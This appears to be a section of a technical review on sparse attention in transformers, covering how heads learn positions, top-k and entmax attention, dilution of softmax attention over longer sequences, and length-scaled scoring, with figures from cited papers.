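Sparse attention is easier to test than low rank because researchers can design a task with a known correct attention pattern, or force a head to attend to only a few tokens. The results depend heavily on whether the unseen sequences are the same length as the training sequences.

### Heads that learn positions in order of importance

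Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, designed a copying task in which the next token depends on the previous twelve. The nearest four, middle four and farthest four tokens each have their own fixed matrix, which turns the average of the group's tokens into scores for the 50 possible next tokens. A softmax converts the sum of the three sets of scores into probabilities for the next token. The groups differ in importance, typically shifting a candidate's score by about 2.0, 1.2 and 0.7.

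A one-layer Transformer with three heads was trained on 9,000 sequences. At the start, every head attends evenly to all positions. After 60 steps, all three attend mainly to the nearest group. By step 300 one head has moved to the middle group, and by step 1,000 each head has a group of its own. The predictions change in the same order, first resembling those of a model that can see only four tokens, then eight, then twelve.

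A simplified version with squared loss and one position per group explains the order in which the heads learn positions. Near the start, attention to a position grows at a rate proportional to the square of its importance minus the average of these squares over all positions. With importances of 2.89, 1.7 and 1 among 40 positions, the most important position gains attention about three times as fast as the second and twelve times as fast as the third. All heads receive nearly the same gradient, so they all go to that position, and each ends up supplying a third of its contribution to the output. This removes 68% of the loss that training can remove. Training gets past this point only because small differences between the heads at the start let one of them move away. Heads that start identical all learn the same pattern and stay there.

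Yüksel and colleagues found that removing weight decay made almost no difference, and that the same stages appeared with plain stochastic gradient descent and with fresh data at every step. The order of the stages therefore comes from the gradients, not from weight decay or a shortage of data.

The simplified version also contains a clear case of implicit bias. After the second stage, the second head could divide its attention between the two most important positions without changing the model's output, provided that the other heads' value matrices subtracted the surplus. Yüksel and colleagues prove that the second head's attention nevertheless moves entirely to the second position, assuming that the other heads adjust quickly and that this head never returns to the first position. This bias cannot affect test error in their model, because the output would be the same on new sequences too.

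### Smaller training sets and fewer positions

As Yüksel and colleagues shrank the training set past certain thresholds, stages disappeared, and with little data the model attended only to the most important positions. For each training set size, they recorded the lowest validation loss and the first step at which the model reached it. Early stopping keeps the model from that step, so it can return a model that ignores positions it has too little data to use.

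They read this as regularisation by the training path. The reasoning is plausible because using a group means estimating a matrix with 2,500 entries. If the group matters little, errors in those estimates can raise test loss by more than omitting it would.

The result supports the idea that a sparser pattern can be better when data are scarce, but not that training favours sparse patterns among equally good fits. A model stopped early has not fitted the training data as well as it could, and someone has to use held-out sequences to decide when to stop. The true rule also uses all twelve positions, so the sparser model is an approximation that helps only until there is enough data. Yüksel and colleagues suggest that early stopping may reduce the data needed, but they did not measure how many sequences it saves compared with another method.

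### Forcing heads to attend to few tokens

In *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus*, Ram, Clarkson and colleagues (2025) built sparsity into the architecture with top-k attention, in which each token attends only to the k tokens with the highest scores. They compared k = 5 with full attention on eight tasks, keeping all other settings the same. Each task had 5,000 training sequences and 2,000 held-out sequences of the same length. Sequences were 40 tokens long in seven tasks and 500 to 600 in ListOps, which involves nested operations on lists of digits.

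Top-k attention learned the training sequences faster on every task except one that all models learned almost immediately. The smallest gain was on ListOps, where it reached 95% training accuracy after 121 passes over the data instead of 167. The largest was on Even Pairs, where it took 6 passes instead of 53. Only two tokens matter in Even Pairs, the first-and-last-letter task that Huang and colleagues analysed.

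The effect on held-out accuracy was much smaller. On ListOps, where guessing gives 10%, the best accuracy during training was 36.3% with top-k attention and 35.1% with full attention. By the end of training, these had fallen to 31.3% and 28.9%. On Even Pairs and two other tasks, the final results were similar. On the remaining four, including parity, full attention fitted every training sequence but did no better than guessing on new ones, and top-k attention did no better than guessing either. Fitting the training data with sparse attention is therefore not enough for generalisation, even to new sequences of the same length.

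Sparse patterns that ignore the content, such as attending only to neighbouring tokens, gave no consistent benefit. Ram and colleagues explain the difference by the range of the scores. A softmax is less sensitive to small changes when its scores are close together, and the five highest scores are usually closer together than the whole set. This lowers a bound on how much replacing one training sequence can change the trained model, which in turn bounds the generalisation gap. The bound does not show whether a head selects the right five tokens.

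### Learning to select tokens from a list

*Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) studies a task in which the input is T random tokens, each with d numbers, and a list of q positions. The model must output the average of the tokens at those positions. The list changes with every sequence, so an attention head cannot memorise which positions to attend to.

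Wang and colleagues prove that a one-layer Transformer trained by gradient descent from zero learns this task with a width that grows only like d + q ln T. A fully connected network that takes the whole sequence as one long vector needs at least Td first-layer neurons to solve it exactly. With their experimental settings (T = 200, d = 5, q = 3), that is at least 1,000 neurons, while the Transformer's W is 175 × 175.

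The word "cannot" in the title is stronger than what the theorem proves. For narrower networks, the theorem shows only that the squared error is at least (T − q)/(Tq(T − 1)), or about 0.0016 in this example. Always answering zero gives an error of d/q ≈ 1.67, about a thousand times as much. The theorem therefore does not rule out a narrow fully connected network that comes very close to the right answer, though it does not address whether training would find one.

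In the Transformer, W converges to a multiple of the identity matrix on the position encodings and to zero elsewhere. Its 170 nonzero singular values are all equal, so its stable rank is 170. After training, the model attends to three of the 200 tokens, so here it solves the task with sparse attention and a W of nearly full rank.

The proof uses the exact average loss over all possible sequences, so it does not cover learning from a finite training set, which Wang and colleagues call an open question. They also trained on sequences of 200 tokens and tested on sequences of 250, 300, 350 and 400. With random position encodings that changed at every step, the error fell towards zero at all four lengths. With one fixed set of encodings, the error never fell below a certain level, probably because training never used the encodings for later positions, as with the absolute-position head of Singh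 and colleagues.

They also prove that, with the changing encodings, the loss at length T₂ is at most of order (T₂/T₁)² times the loss at the training length T₁. Doubling the length can thus multiply a small loss by about four. The ratio is squared because the total attention on wrong tokens grows with their number, and the loss squares the resulting error.

### How longer sequences dilute attention

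The same leak affects any softmax head. Suppose the right token's score exceeds every other token's by a lead g, and all the others are equal. Among T tokens, its share of the attention is

1 / (1 + (T − 1)e^(−g)).

To reach a share p, the lead has to be ln(T − 1) + ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Tokens | Share with a lead of 5 | Lead needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 5.1 |
| 100 | 60% | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 13% | 9.9 |
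| 10,000 | 1.5% | 12.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 16.8 |

Every tenfold increase in the sequence length T adds 2.3 to the required lead. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the same rule, with a lead of about ln T needed to get half of the attention.

Training on short sequences does little to build the lead a head needs on long ones, because an attention share of 94% already leaves little loss to remove. Doubling W would raise the lead from 5 to 10 and the share among 1,000 tokens from 13% to 96%, without changing W's rank, direction or choice of token. Two heads can therefore match on every property that the margin theory predicts, and look equally sparse on the training sequences, while only one works on longer inputs.

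### Dilution in a trained retriever

Real models show this effect. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 600-million-parameter language model to read a collection of documents and a question, and to output the code of the document that answers it. The training collections had 256 documents, while the test collections had 500 to 10,000, up to about a million tokens. The table shows results for web-search questions. Its last row is a conventional retriever built from the same base model, which scores each document separately and so has no softmax across documents.

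| Documents | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant document's part of one attention layer's output | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Correct answers, language model | 95.8% | 75.2% | 43.8% | 18.8% | 0.2% |
| Correct answers, conventional retriever | 95.5% | 75.2% | 52.8% | 38.5% | 20.2% |

The total size of the layer's output fell by only about 36%, but nearly all of the remaining signal came from irrelevant documents. The conventional retriever also got much worse, because larger collections contain more near-misses. Dilution can therefore account only for the gap between the last two rows. Gemini 3 Flash, an off-the-shelf commercial model, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same test.

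Dilution doesn't fully explain that gap either. With 500 documents, at least one head in the layer gave the relevant document its highest score for 98% of questions. This fell to 33% with 5,000 documents and 8% with 10,000. (One of the paper's tables lists this figure as near 100% at every size, which contradicts the text.) When the wrong document has the highest score, sharpening the attention shifts more weight to that document.

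### Scaling the scores with length

A common remedy multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the length of the input. In a method called Scalable-Softmax, the factor is s ln N for N competing items, so a lead of g gives a share of about

1 / (1 + N^(1 − sg)).

The outcome depends on whether sg is above 1. With s = 0.43, the starting value that Gollapudi and colleagues used, a lead of g = 3 gives the leading item 86% of the attention among 500 items and 94% among 10,000. A lead of 2 gives it 30% and 22%, respectively. In their retriever, this scaling raised accuracy with 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%, although the relevant document received only 1.9% of the layer's attention.

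Researchers disagree about how fast the factor should grow. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, find that ln n is the critical rate for n tokens in a simplified model. With slower growth, all tokens collapse towards one direction, and with faster growth, each token attends only to itself. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that no single rate is right for all heads, because the right rate depends on how close the other scores are to the highest. For each distance t, they count the tokens within t of the highest score, including the highest-scoring token, and divide the logarithm of this count by t. The required factor is determined by the largest of these values over all t.

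Suppose three competitors lie within 0.5 of the leader and a thousand tokens lie within 5. The three competitors require a scaling of about ln 4/0.5 ≈ 2.8, while the thousand tokens require only ln 1,000/5 ≈ 1.4, so the close competitors determine how much scaling the head needs. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) similarly concludes that the right scale depends on how many keys lie very close to the query.

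Measurements also vary. When Hayase and Karakida tested Qwen-7B-Chat on inputs longer than its training window, predictions were best when the factor grew like (ln n)² or slightly faster, rather than like ln n, the model's default. In a small GPT-style model they trained with an adjustable factor for each length, the factor grew roughly like the square root of ln n.

### Removing tokens from the softmax

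The other family of remedies gives most tokens no attention. Gollapudi and colleagues used the model's middle layers to select the 256 most promising documents, and the later layers attended only to those. This raised accuracy with 10,000 documents to 18.8%, close to that of the conventional retriever. The training collections also contained 256 documents, so the later layers never attended to more documents than they had in training.

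Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, replace softmax with entmax. Their version gives a token with score z a share of (z/2 − τ)², or nothing if z/2 is below τ, where τ makes the shares add up to one. Any token that trails the leader by 2 or more therefore gets exactly zero, so a token that leads all others by 5 keeps all the attention at any sequence length. A token that leads equally scored competitors by 1 gets 53% of the attention among 10 tokens and 28% among 1,000, whereas softmax would give it 23% and 0.3%.

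The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers from small Transformers trained on sequences of 64 tokens and tested on much longer ones. It compares softmax, top-k attention with k = 32, and an adaptive entmax in which each head learns how to scale its scores with length.

| Task | Test length | Softmax | Top-k | Adaptive entmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three tasks | 64 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
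| Recalling the partner of a key | 256 | 100 | 6.2 | 100 |
| Recalling the partner of a key | 65,536 | 3.0 | 0 | 95.3 |
| Copying | 4,096 | 85.5 | 0 | 86.6 |
| Sorting | 256 | 0 | 0 | 79.7 |
| Sorting | 512 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The methods perform the same at the training length. On longer inputs, top-k attention does worse than softmax on two of the three tasks, even though its patterns are always sparse. The speed-up that Ram and colleagues found for top-k attention at a fixed length is therefore not evidence that its patterns carry over to longer sequences.

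Vasylenko and colleagues also trained language models with 420 million parameters on passages of 2,048 tokens. On medical papers of that length, adaptive entmax lowered perplexity by 2% compared with softmax, from 18.05 to 17.69. At 16,000 tokens, the reduction was 29%, from 18.23 to 12.90. When the models had to find one planted fact, both were almost perfect at 2,000 tokens. At 16,000 tokens, the softmax model found the fact 0.8% of the time and the entmax model 97.4%. On a harder version of the test, both models did poorly at 8,000 tokens, where adaptive entmax reached only 25%.

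### When the rule itself depends on few tokens

Sparse attention can carry over to longer sequences only if the rule needs few tokens at every length. In *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) study tasks where each answer depends on k informative tokens and the rest of the sequence is random background. They prove that an idealised attention head that minimises the expected loss on short sequences also does well on longer ones, as long as k stays fixed and the informative tokens lie close together.

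Position coupling removes the need for related tokens to be close together by giving them the same position number, as with a letter and its copy in a reversed string. In experiments on synthetic tasks, performance on longer sequences improved steadily as k fell. The sparsity is a property of the task, and the proof does not show that gradient descent would prefer a sparse pattern. The proof also needs an assumption about the longer sequences, since a model that differs from the true rule on even one long input will fail if the test consists of that input.

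For other rules, the correct attention pattern is spread out. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) studies a task in which the model must predict a token that has not yet appeared in the sequence, so every earlier token matters. If a head attends evenly to s tokens, each one's effect on the prediction shrinks like 1/s, so dilution occurs even without distractors. A sparser pattern would lose information. The paper instead proposes normalising after the attention step, which restores some of the lost strength and improves results on longer sequences.

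A change in content can also cause failure, even when length does not. Gollapudi and colleagues tested their retriever on LIMIT, a benchmark of short biographies in which relevance depends on matching words rather than similar meaning. With only 46 biographies, far fewer than the number of documents in training, the model found a relevant one for 35% of questions, compared with 96% on web search questions with 500 documents. Training with length-scaled scores raised the 35% to 50%. Dilution was not the problem at that size, so the gain must come from another effect of the scaling.
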